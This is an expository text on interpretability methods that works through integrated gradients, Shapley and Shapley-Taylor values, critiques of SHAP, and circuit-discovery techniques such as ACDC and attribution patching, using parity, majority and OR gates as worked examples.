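Occlusion and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline use only outputs at the corners of the cube, where all correct parity networks produce the same outputs. Integrated gradients also uses outputs between the corners, where the networks can differ.

Along the path from 000 to 111, the zigzag's slope with respect to each of the three inputs is +1 up to α = 1/3, −1 up to α = 2/3 and +1 after that. Each input therefore scores 1/3 − 1/3 + 1/3 = 1/3.

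The XOR tree first computes y, the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and then the XOR of y and x₃. Each block takes two inputs, a and b, and computes ReLU(a + b) − 2ReLU(a + b − 1). Its slope with respect to a + b is +1 when a + b is below 1 and −1 when it is above 1. At position α on the path, x₁, x₂ and x₃ all equal α.

1. In the first block, the sum is 2α, which passes 1 at α = 1/2. So y equals 2α before that point and 2 − 2α after it.
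2. In the second block, the sum is y + x₃, which equals 3α up to α = 1/2 and 2 − α from there on. It passes 1 at α = 1/3 and stays above 1 until the very end of the path.
3. Only the second block reads x₃ directly, so the slope for x₃ is the slope of that block. For x₁ and x₂, the chain rule multiplies the slopes of both blocks.

| Part of the path | Length | Slope for x₁ and x₂ | Slope for x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
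| α from 0 to 1/3 | 1/3 | (+1)(+1) = +1 | +1 |
| α from 1/3 to 1/2 | 1/6 | (+1)(−1) = −1 | −1 |
| α from 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 | (−1)(−1) = +1 | −1 |

The integral is 1/3 − 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 for x₁ and x₂, and 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/2 = −1/3 for x₃. The scores (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) add up to 1, as they should. But x₃ gets the negative score only because the builder paired x₁ and x₂ first. Pairing x₂ and x₃ first would give (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

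The other XOR block, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), gives a third set of scores, (0, 0, 1). Since x₁ and x₂ are equal all along the path, both ReLUs in the first block always have an input of 0, where ReLU has no derivative. Software assigns a slope there, but the two units' contributions cancel whatever that slope is, so x₁ and x₂ score 0. The second block then outputs x₃ unchanged, so x₃ scores 1.

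These results are consistent with the axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. It requires a method to give two networks the same scores if their outputs are equal for all inputs, including the points between the corners, even if the networks compute those outputs differently. The zigzag and the first XOR tree agree on bits, but at (2/3, 2/3, 2/3) the zigzag outputs 0 and the tree outputs 2/3, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the zigzag and the folding network, whose outputs agree everywhere, and integrated gradients gives both of them 1/3 per input.

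The unequal scores do not break the symmetry axiom either, because the first tree's continuous function is not symmetric in its inputs, even though parity is. The tree's function outputs 0 at (1/2, 1/2, 1) and 1 at (1, 1/2, 1/2), which contain the same three numbers in a different order.

Training a network with a loss computed only on bits doesn't directly constrain its outputs for input values between them. Two networks with perfect accuracy on parity can therefore have different integrated gradients, because they can respond differently to these intermediate values, which never occur as inputs.

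### Terms for groups of inputs

A single number per input has no place to record that two inputs cancel or back each other up. Interaction scores give groups of inputs their own numbers. One way to find them is the Fourier expansion of a Boolean function, which codes 1 as +1 and 0 as −1, in both the inputs and the output. Every Boolean function then has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of products of its inputs:

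F(x) = Σ F̂(T) · ∏ xᵢ

The sum covers all sets T of inputs, and each product covers the inputs in T. The weight F̂(T) is the average of F(x) times that product over all 2ⁿ inputs. For three bits, the expansions are:

- OR = 3/4 + 1/4 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1/4 (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 1/4 x₁x₂x₃
- Majority = 1/2 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 1/2 x₁x₂x₃
- Parity = x₁x₂x₃

The weight of x₁ in majority is 1/2 because x₁ equals the output on six of the eight inputs and differs on the other two, and (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. The product x₁x₂x₃ equals the output only at 111 and 000, so its weight is (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. At 111 the formula gives 3/2 − 1/2 = 1, and at 110, coded as (1, 1, −1), it gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

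Parity has one term, which contains all the inputs. No smaller group of inputs carries any information about the output, which is also why sparse parity is hard for gradient descent.

An input's influence equals the sum of the squared weights of all terms in the expansion that contain it. This gives 4 · (1/4)² = 1/4 for OR, (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 for majority, and 1 for parity.

The weight of a single input is the average change in the output, on the 0 and 1 scale, when that input goes from 0 to 1. These averages are 1/4 for OR, 1/2 for majority and 0 for parity. For OR and majority they equal the influence, because switching an input on never lowers the output. For parity, half of the changes are upward and half downward, so they cancel. This average is called the Banzhaf index in voting theory. It differs from the Shapley value only in counting all sets T equally, which is enough to distinguish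 the three functions at 111.

The Fourier expansion describes the function as a whole. The Shapley-Taylor index scores groups for one input relative to a baseline. The user first chooses the size k of the largest groups to score. For k = 2, a single input scores v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when added alone to the baseline. The score of a pair is built from the quantity

δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

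which measures how far the joint effect of i and j differs from the sum of their separate effects. The index averages δᵢⱼ(T) over random orders, with T as the set of inputs that come before both i and j. As a formula, the pair's score is (2/n) Σ δᵢⱼ(T)/C(n − 1, |T|), where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1. All the scores together add up to the change in output.

For two-bit parity at (1, 1), each input scores 1 and the pair scores −2. The total is still 0, but scoring the pair separately shows that the interaction cancels the individual effects.

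With three bits, the third bit comes before both members of a pair in a third of all orders. At 111, a pair's score is therefore two thirds of δ for the empty set plus one third of δ for the set containing the third bit. These two values of δ are −1 and 0 for OR, 1 and −1 for majority, and −2 and 2 for parity. The table shows the resulting scores and those for k = 3.

| Function | Single input, k = 2 | Pair, k = 2 | Single input, k = 3 | Pair, k = 3 | Triple, k = 3 |
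|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Parity | 1 | −2/3 | 1 | −2 | 4 |

Scores for single inputs and pairs distinguish majority from OR and parity, because majority's inputs have an effect only in combination. But these scores are identical for OR and parity. In both, the second input adds less than it would alone. The third input restores parity's output and does nothing in OR, but averaging over orders hides this difference. Only the score for all three inputs together distinguishes them. Scoring every group of n inputs takes 2ⁿ − 1 scores, about a million for 20 inputs, whereas scoring only single inputs and pairs takes 210.

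The scores for k = 3 are the coefficients of the function written as a polynomial in bits of 0 and 1. For parity, they are 1 for single inputs, −2 for pairs and 4 for the triple, as in the polynomial that introduced Minsky and Papert's theorem. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the inputs in its term. Each input appears in one term alone, in two pairs and in the triple, so for parity it gets 1 − 2/2 − 2/2 + 4/3 = 1/3. Each input also gets 1/3 for OR (1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/3) and for majority (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3).

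Integrated gradients agrees with the Shapley value if the network's output follows the same polynomial between the corners too. At the point (α, α, α) on the path from 000 to 111, a term with k inputs and coefficient c has a slope of cαᵏ⁻¹ with respect to each of those inputs. Integrating this slope from α = 0 to α = 1 gives c/k, the equal share that the Shapley value assigns to each input. ReLU networks generally don't follow the polynomial between the corners, so any agreement between the two methods must come from another property, such as the symmetry of the zigzag.

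### Inputs that a rule can leave out

The examples so far concern information that a correct Shapley value leaves out. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make the more serious claim that exact Shapley values can rank inputs wrongly. They judge these rankings using minimal sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if their values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and minimal if dropping any member would lose that guarantee. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

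At 111, the minimal sufficient sets are the three single inputs for OR, the three pairs for majority, and the full set for parity. All inputs are therefore relevant in all three functions. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2024), in *Saliency Methods are Encoders*, apply a similar principle to AND, OR and XOR gates to decide which inputs twelve attribution methods should rank highest. Their three-input XOR differs from parity because it is true only when exactly one input is 1.

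The clearest counterexample comes from Marques-Silva and Huang. Their function of four bits outputs 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. At 0000 the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output, and no smaller set does, so x₁ is irrelevant. To compute its Shapley value in the averaged version, one compares the average output before and after fixing x₁ at 0:

| Other bits already fixed at 0 | Average output, x₁ free | Average output, x₁ = 0 | Change |
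|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, each row is equally likely, so the score of x₁ is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The other three inputs score about −0.12 each, so x₁ has the largest score in absolute value even though it is irrelevant.

A relevant input can also score 0. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a function that outputs x₁ when x₃ = 0 and x₂ when x₃ = 1. At the input 111, {x₂, x₃} is a minimal sufficient set, so x₃ is relevant. Fixing x₃ at 1 lowers the average output from 3/4 to 1/2 if only x₁ is already fixed, and raises it from 3/4 to 1 if only x₂ is. It changes nothing if neither or both are fixed, so x₃ scores 0, by the same cancellation as in two-bit parity.

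The problem also occurs in a mild form for OR. At the input 100, x₁ alone guarantees the output, which makes x₂ and x₃ irrelevant, yet the averaged version gives them −1/12 each and gives x₁ 7/24. With a fixed baseline of 000, the scores are 1, 0 and 0, as the logical standard requires. However, as with the heart rate of 0, an input that equals its fixed baseline value always scores 0. For x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) at 001, x₁ = 0 is enough to force the output to 0, but x₁ scores 0 with the baseline 000.

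Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such cases exist for larger numbers of inputs too. One construction starts with two different functions A and B of the same bits, where B outputs 1 whenever A does. A new bit selects A when it is 0 and B when it is 1. On an input where the new bit is 1 and both functions output 0, the new bit is irrelevant, because any values that force B to 0 also force A to 0. But its score is positive, because selecting B never lowers the average output and sometimes raises it. This works for any total of three or more bits. For every total of four or more, they also constructed a function and an input where an irrelevant bit has the largest absolute score.

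Marques-Silva and Huang measured how common the problems are by computing exact scores for all 65,534 non-constant functions of four bits on all 16 inputs.

| Problem | Functions affected on at least one input | Share of all function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant input scores 0 | 11.90% | 4.1% |
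| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The first column counts a function as affected if even one of its 16 inputs shows the problem. The second column, calculated from their counts, puts those figures in proportion. Nonzero scores for irrelevant inputs are usual, but the reversal at 0000 is rare. Random four-bit truth tables are also not a good model of the functions that people want to explain.

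### What the counterexamples prove

A reader can confirm the calculations from the truth tables. The disagreement is over whether an irrelevant input should score 0.

Huang and Marques-Silva base their case on what advocates of the method have promised, quoting early work in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko state that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. Whether the counterexamples break this promise depends on the meaning of "no influence". The Shapley axiom covers inputs that make no difference in any combination. In the four-bit function, x₁ makes a difference in many combinations, but not when x₂, x₃ and x₄ have their actual values. The Shapley values therefore satisfy the axiom but fail the stricter logical standard.

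One can also argue that x₁ deserves some credit at 0000. While x₁ is 0, flipping any one of the other bits changes the output, but if x₁ were 1, no change to the other bits would. The value of x₁ therefore determines how close the input is to one with a different output, even though it isn't needed to guarantee the current output. This information is useful for judging how secure the output is, but not for finding the shortest rule that explains it.

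*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), a follow-up paper, answers another objection, that there are other definitions of the Shapley value, by saying that it uses the well-established one behind SHAP. For the four-bit function, any fixed baseline with x₁ = 0 gives x₁ a score of 0, as the logical standard requires. With the baseline 1111, however, x₁ scores 1/4 and the other inputs −1/12 each, so the irrelevant input still comes first. The same paper points out that Shapley values do not match adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter the output. A minimal change of this kind never includes an irrelevant input, so adversarial examples agree with the logical standard.

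The problem also occurs in models whose outputs are not Boolean. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model of two bits that outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x₂. At 11, x₁ alone guarantees the output, but it has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has a value of 1/4. These values depend on the outputs for x₁ = 0, even though those outputs play no part in the prediction at 11. The paper also describes continuous models with the same defect. It defines scores as "misleading" when they disagree with relevance, so the claim that Shapley values mislead depends on how well that standard can be justified.

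Academic reception has been mixed. NeurIPS did not accept *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, and the paper recommends reading the public reviews. An extensively revised version of the report by Marques-Silva and Huang appeared in *Communications of the ACM*. Other researchers responded with new scores. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several, including a proposal by Biradar and colleagues to use power indices, a family of voting measures that includes the Banzhaf index.

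Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change what it averages. They set v(T) to 1 if the values of the inputs in T guarantee the output, and to 0 otherwise. An input then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. This correction has the following effects on the examples above:

- In the four-bit function at 0000, x₁ scores 0 and the other inputs 1/3 each.
- In the selector function at 111, x₃ scores 1/6 instead of 0. The score of x₁ is also 1/6 and that of x₂ is 2/3.
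- In two-bit parity at 11, each bit scores 1/2, so the cancellation is gone.
- In OR, majority and parity at 111, every input still scores 1/3.

The last result follows from symmetry, as before. Adding an input never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the corrected scores are also never negative. They therefore can't show that an input counted against the output that occurred.

The corrected scores are harder to compute, because checking that a set of features guarantees a complex model's output may take impractically long. Létoffé and colleagues therefore describe a tool, nuSHAP, that checks only a sample of inputs and treats a set as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average similarity was 0.84 for a small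 dataset of iris flowers and 0 for images of handwritten digits. These figures measure how closely the two rankings agree, and low agreement indicates errors in SHAP only if one already accepts relevance as the standard.

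## Scoring internal components: ablation and patching on logic gates

The two patching tests for internal components, noising and denoising, usually change one component at a time. Noising a component is occlusion applied inside the network, with the component's value from the corrupted run as the baseline. When the components feed a logic gate, one can work out by hand which of them each test will detect.

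### Patching one component at a time

Suppose three components feed a gate and affect the output only through it. All three are in state 1 on the clean run and state 0 on the corrupted run, and S is the number in state 1. Noising one component lowers S from 3 to 2, and denoising one raises S from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the gate's output changes when one component is patched and when two are patched together. The last row is for a gate that outputs S. The values are derived from the truth tables, not from experiments.

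| Gate | Noising one (3 to 2) | Denoising one (0 to 1) | Noising two (3 to 1) | Denoising two (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Noising one input at a time identifies the inputs to AND, and denoising one at a time identifies the inputs to OR. Neither identifies the inputs to three-input majority, because its output changes between S = 1 and S = 2, and single patches test only the steps from S = 3 to S = 2 and from S = 0 to S = 1. In general, noising one input changes the output of an n-input threshold gate only if the threshold is n, and denoising one changes it only if the threshold is 1. For a five-input majority gate, three inputs must be patched together to change the output.

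For parity, both tests give every component a score of 1, exactly as they do for a plain sum. The difference appears only when two components change together. The sum then changes by 2, while parity returns to its original output. (The Shapley value also covers the middle step, but it averages all three steps into one number.)

### The choice of prompts and metric

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same asymmetry for two-input AND and OR gates. They illustrate it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts are random words.

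Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, since corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation reflects everything that came before it, whereas restoring either the head's output or "Peace" alone leaves the other corrupted. A successful denoising patch therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes, but may miss the earlier parts.

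The prompts can also make one gate look like another. If one input to a three-way majority gate has the same state on both runs, patching it does nothing, and the gate acts as an OR of the other two inputs if the fixed input is on, or an AND if it is off. One of the two tests then finds those two inputs but assigns them to the wrong type of gate.

The choice of metric can even create a majority gate. Suppose a model's logit difference, its score for the right word minus its score for the wrong one, is S − 1.5, where S is the number of active heads out of three. The model answers correctly when this difference is positive, so it needs at least two active heads. Both tests give every head a score of 0 if the experimenter measures accuracy, but 1 if the experimenter measures the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that discrete metrics such as accuracy can hide important contributors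 in this way. They recommend continuous metrics for finding a circuit, and consider accuracy more suitable for confirming one.

### Three search methods on an OR gate

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports a test of three automated search methods on a transformer with an OR gate. The model has one layer and two attention heads. Its residual stream, the running total that each part of a transformer reads and adds to, holds a single number. Both heads output 1, and the ReLU layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where x and y are the outputs of the heads. The researchers used one prompt and set removed activations to zero. A complete circuit would include both heads.

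| Method | Heads found | Other parts found |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One | None |
| HISP | Neither | The network's input |
| SP | One | Several |

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, testing the removal of one edge at a time. If removing an edge changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves it out for the rest of the search. Removing the first head gives 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, the original output, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second head as well gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so ACDC keeps the second head, and which head it keeps depends only on the search order.

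HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) ranks heads by gradient-based scores. When both heads are at 1, the ReLU's input is −1, so the gradient is 0 for both heads and HISP detects neither.

Subnetwork Probing (SP) trains a mask that switches components on or off, with a penalty for keeping too many. One head is enough to reproduce the output, so the penalty leads SP to drop the other. SP and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) both include the network's input by default, which accounts for some of the extra components. The researchers could not explain why SP also kept the key and value inputs of the head it found.

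The same steps give ACDC's behaviour on the other gates. With three active inputs, it keeps all three for AND and parity, two for majority and one for OR. For AND, OR and majority, the inputs it keeps form a minimal sufficient set, as in the logical approach to input scores. ACDC does better than single patches on majority because its first removal leaves S = 2, where each remaining input is necessary.

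The researchers thought there were many easy fixes for OR gates, but prioritized explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements would help most.

### Missed causes

Under the counterfactual theory of causation, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory along with its known problems. In a standard example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one rock would not have saved the bottle, so neither counts as a cause under the theory. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and an OR gate with two active inputs has the same structure.

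A related problem is preemption, where one cause blocks a second, which acts only when the first is absent. Backup attention heads are an example. Mueller considers preemption easier to detect than overdetermination, because an experimenter can remove the components already found and search again. With overdetermination, the first search may find nothing to remove.

Mueller recommends switching a component off when it is active and giving it a high activation when it is not. A component counts as a cause if switching it off weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This extends noising and denoising to cases without a matched pair of prompts. According to the table above, the rule works for inputs to AND, OR and parity, but still misses inputs to majority when they all change state between the two runs. Mueller also recommends more varied prompts, which could help by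 holding some of those inputs fixed.

It isn't clear how often this matters in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components contribute to the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing one still measurably changes that output.

Mueller's second problem is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. A component may affect a second one, and the second may affect the output, without the first having any effect on the output. The two-unit network for majority of three is an exact example. It computes ReLU(S − 1) − ReLU(S − 2), so at S = 3 its units output 2 and 1. Switching off one input reduces these to 1 and 0, and the output remains 1. Setting either unit alone to 0, however, changes the output. A search based only on effects on the output would find both hidden units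 and none of the inputs.

Mueller encountered a practical case in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier study had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists. The circuit contained a feature (a pattern of activations with an identifiable meaning) for the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computed this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature instead of the final output, and found a chain of earlier features. The earliest responded to particular numbers, later ones to lists of numbers, and the last to increasing lists. But tracing every local effect this way would make a circuit too large to understand.

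### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen and colleagues use the asymmetry between noising and denoising to find and label gates. They consider a receiver, such as an attention head, and the senders that feed it. In an AND gate, removing any one sender almost eliminates the receiver's effect on the output. In an OR gate, the effect persists as long as one sender remains. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately, as in the sum row of the table.

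The comparison covers three kinds of circuit search. Greedy search, such as ACDC, tests one edge at a time and keeps earlier removals in place. Linear estimation, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge with a gradient. Differentiable masking, such as EdgePruning, trains a mask over the edges.

| Search | With noising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | All AND and ADDER edges, some OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, some AND edges |
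| Linear estimation | All AND and ADDER edges, no OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, no AND edges |
| Differentiable masking | All AND and ADDER edges, some OR edges | All OR and ADDER edges, some AND edges |

Chen and colleagues confirmed these results on a toy transformer modelled on the one used to test ACDC. It computed AND and OR with the usual ReLU formulas. For ADDER, the ReLU layer passed on the sum of two head outputs, 1 and 1.5.

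Their analysis also explains why faithful circuits are often incomplete. Suppose B₁ = A₁ AND A₂, B₂ = A₃ OR A₄, and the output is B₁ + B₂. The smallest faithful circuit needs A₁ and A₂ but only one of A₃ and A₄. The smallest set of edges whose removal disables the behaviour includes those from both A₃ and A₄ but from only one of A₁ and A₂. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore leave out redundant OR edges even when it works perfectly.

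The combined procedure has three steps:

1. Search with noising and again with denoising, aiming for about the same number of edges in both circuits.
2. Label an edge AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both.
3. Build the final circuit from the combined scores. For ACDC and EAP, this means adding the noising and denoising scores of each edge. For EdgePruning, it means training two masks separately and averaging them.

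The noising and denoising circuits in the first step must be similar in size. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the second step would mislabel them as AND. The procedure at most doubles the compute needed for a search.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues applied the procedure to GPT-2 small on three tasks: completing the sentence with Mary and John, finishing a year so that it comes after an earlier one, and choosing a pronoun that agrees with its subject.

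The labels were checked by removing one or two edges from the same receiver. The table shows an example with two edges per gate and gives the gate's remaining effect on the output, measured as a change in KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ).

| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge removed | Both edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
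| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

These values fit the definitions closely. The groupings of heads also made sense on the first task, where nearly all OR gates joined heads with the same function and AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, heads that continue a repeated pattern needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that look at the previous word.

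The proportions of the three gates depended on the search method, so they can't be taken as a description of GPT-2 itself. In circuits with 100 edges for the first task, ACDC found roughly equal numbers of each gate, while EdgePruning labelled about two thirds of the edges ADDER.

The next table shows completeness on the first task, measured as the model's accuracy after removing a 1,000-edge circuit. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

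| Search method | Noising circuit removed | Denoising circuit removed | Combined circuit removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| EdgePruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The combined circuits were more complete than the noising circuits for all three methods, but denoising alone gave most of the improvement. With 100 edges, the gain was largest for EAP, where accuracy after removal was 0.74 for noising, 0.53 for denoising and 0.51 for the combination. This agrees with the prediction that EAP finds no OR edges under noising.

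The combined procedure also made the results more consistent between runs. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the first task, the combined procedure reduced the average difference by about 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning. This fits their explanation that ACDC's choice among redundant edges depends on search order, while EdgePruning's choice depends on the initial values of its mask. They report only the reductions, so it is unclear how much variation remained.

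Faithfulness hardly improved. On average, the combined and noising circuits were about equally faithful and the denoising circuits less so, although EAP's noising circuits were much less faithful than its combined ones. In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues admit that the small improvement makes it hard to show that their circuits are better than existing ones, and they describe their contribution as mainly theoretical. The conference version leaves out this admission.

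The conference version adds a small experiment on a possible use, in which the researchers found and removed circuits for producing harmful responses. The model's accuracy at reproducing those responses fell from about 93% to 29% with EAP, 31% with EdgePruning, and 13% with the combined procedure. The researchers call this a toy task, and it doesn't show whether the model kept its other abilities.

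### Majority and parity in the three-gate framework

Both versions of the paper claim that any circuit can be decomposed into AND, OR and ADDER gates. Majority and parity show that this claim is incomplete.

A single receiver that computes majority of three fits none of the definitions. Majority is equivalent to an OR of three ANDs, but computing it that way requires intermediate receivers that the network may not have. Chen and colleagues' procedure would not recover this decomposition. If all three senders change state between the runs, EAP scores them all 0, while ACDC discards the first sender it tests and keeps the other two, under both noising and denoising. Those two senders therefore appear in both circuits, and the procedure labels them ADDER.

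Parity poses a more basic problem. Switching on a sender never lowers the output of an AND, OR or ADDER gate, and the same is true of any network made from these gates. But in parity, going from one active input to two changes the output from 1 to 0. No arrangement of the three gates can therefore compute parity. It becomes possible if some terms in a sum can be negative:

Parity of three = OR − majority + AND

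At S = 2, for example, this gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Negative contributions also occur in trained models. Heimersheim and Nanda mention attention heads that consistently lower performance on a task.

The procedure would label all three parity inputs ADDER, since both tests find them. The two-removal check would expose the error, because a second removal increases the effect for ADDER but cancels it for parity. In the conference version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that XOR gates may exist and that comparing the two circuits can't identify them. They argue that their labels still cover every edge in the two circuits, but this is true by definition, because each edge must be in the first circuit only, the second only or both. The labels describe how an edge responds to two tests, which may not be enough to identify the gate.

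The usual checks on a finished circuit can miss an omitted input. When all three inputs to majority are active, a circuit containing only two of them gives the right output on its own, and removing those two from the full network leaves S = 1, which changes the output to 0. The circuit therefore passes as both faithful and complete, although it lacks an input that has the same role as the other two. The stricter test by Wang and colleagues detects the omission because, after one member of the circuit is removed, the circuit outputs 0, while the full network still has two active inputs and outputs 1.

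An incomplete circuit for parity can pass even the stricter test. When all three inputs are active, a circuit containing only one of them outputs 1, as does the full network. Removing that input makes both output 0, since the other two inputs cancel in the full network. The circuit has no other subsets to remove, so one of the gate's three inputs passes as a complete circuit.

Chen and colleagues prefer the simpler test, which removes the whole circuit, because the stricter test relies on sampling subsets and gives noisy results. For ACDC circuits, the stricter test gave a score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, even with 30 samples, while the simpler test gave 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The two scores measure different things, but the simpler test's score varied much less. For a majority gate, however, the simpler test misses the error.

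### A hidden unit that matters on some inputs

With three inputs, the alternating-sign network implements the formula for parity in terms of OR, majority and AND. Its hidden units U₁, U₂ and U₃ compute those three functions, respectively. The next table, also a derivation, shows the output when one hidden unit's activation is set to 0.

| S | Hidden units | Normal output | Without U₁ | Without U₂ | Without U₃ |
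|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At S = 2, U₂ cancels U₁, and removing U₂ makes the output wrong. At S = 3, U₂ is also active, but removing it only raises the output neuron's sum from 1 to 2. Both values exceed the threshold of 1/2, so the output does not change. Someone who tested only the input 111 would conclude that U₂ is unnecessary.

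Averaging over all eight inputs gives each unit a nonzero score. Removing U₁ changes the output on four inputs, removing U₂ on three, and removing U₃ on one. These counts partly reflect how many inputs have each value of S. If the test used only the input 111, U₃ would appear as important as U₁.

Patching between 111 and 000 gives the same result as removal at S = 3. Noising and denoising both identify U₁ and U₃ but miss U₂. A circuit made of U₁ and U₃ gives the right output on both inputs, but outputs 1 instead of 0 on every input with two active bits. Denoising U₃ alone creates the pattern 0, 0, 1, which no input to this network can produce.

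A continuous metric would show the effect of U₂ at S = 3. Removing U₂ raises the output neuron's sum by 1 at both S = 2 and S = 3, but at S = 3 the threshold keeps the output from changing.

### Gradient approximations

Patching every component separately requires at least one run of the model for each. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on a single gradient calculation. If M is the output metric, a the component's activation and δ the change that the patch would make, the estimate is

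M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. This is exact if the metric changes linearly along the patch.

A score of 0 from this formula can be correct or a false negative. It is correct in the OR gate used to test ACDC, where removing one head does nothing, and the circuit is incomplete only because neither method considers removing both heads. For an example of a false negative, suppose that a single component with activation 3 feeds the function 1 − ReLU(1 − a). Removing the component changes the output from 1 to 0, but the estimated effect is 0 because the function is flat at a = 3.

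*AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one of two sources of false negatives in language models. When one position already has nearly all of a head's attention, a small change in the attention scores has little effect, even though a full patch might redirect the head. In one comparison, most of the improvement came from correcting how the method handles queries and keys, the vectors that determine these scores.

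The other source is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the two gradients have opposite signs, their sum may be close to 0. The paper's method, GradDrop, sets the gradient to zero at one later layer at a time so that the two parts no longer cancel. In two of the three largest false negatives it corrected, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect. The majority network has a similar cancellation at S = 3, where the gradient is +1 through one hidden unit and −1 through the other. GradDrop would not separate these, because both units are in the same layer.

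Gradient scores can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimated and true patching effects correlate only weakly for individual edges, with an R² of 0.27. The line of best fit suggests that the estimates were about twice the true effects. When the researchers gradually moved one extreme edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value, the effect rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

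Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct for this curvature by adding a second-order term:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. For a metric equal to a², removing an activation of 1 changes the output by −1. The gradient alone gives an estimate of −2, and the second-order term adds 1, which makes the estimate exact. Calculating this term requires only the product of H and δ, not the whole matrix, so the corrected estimate takes about three times as much computation as a single gradient.

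The reliability score is half the absolute value of δᵀHδ, divided by the absolute value of the first estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang propose scoring all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with poor reliability.

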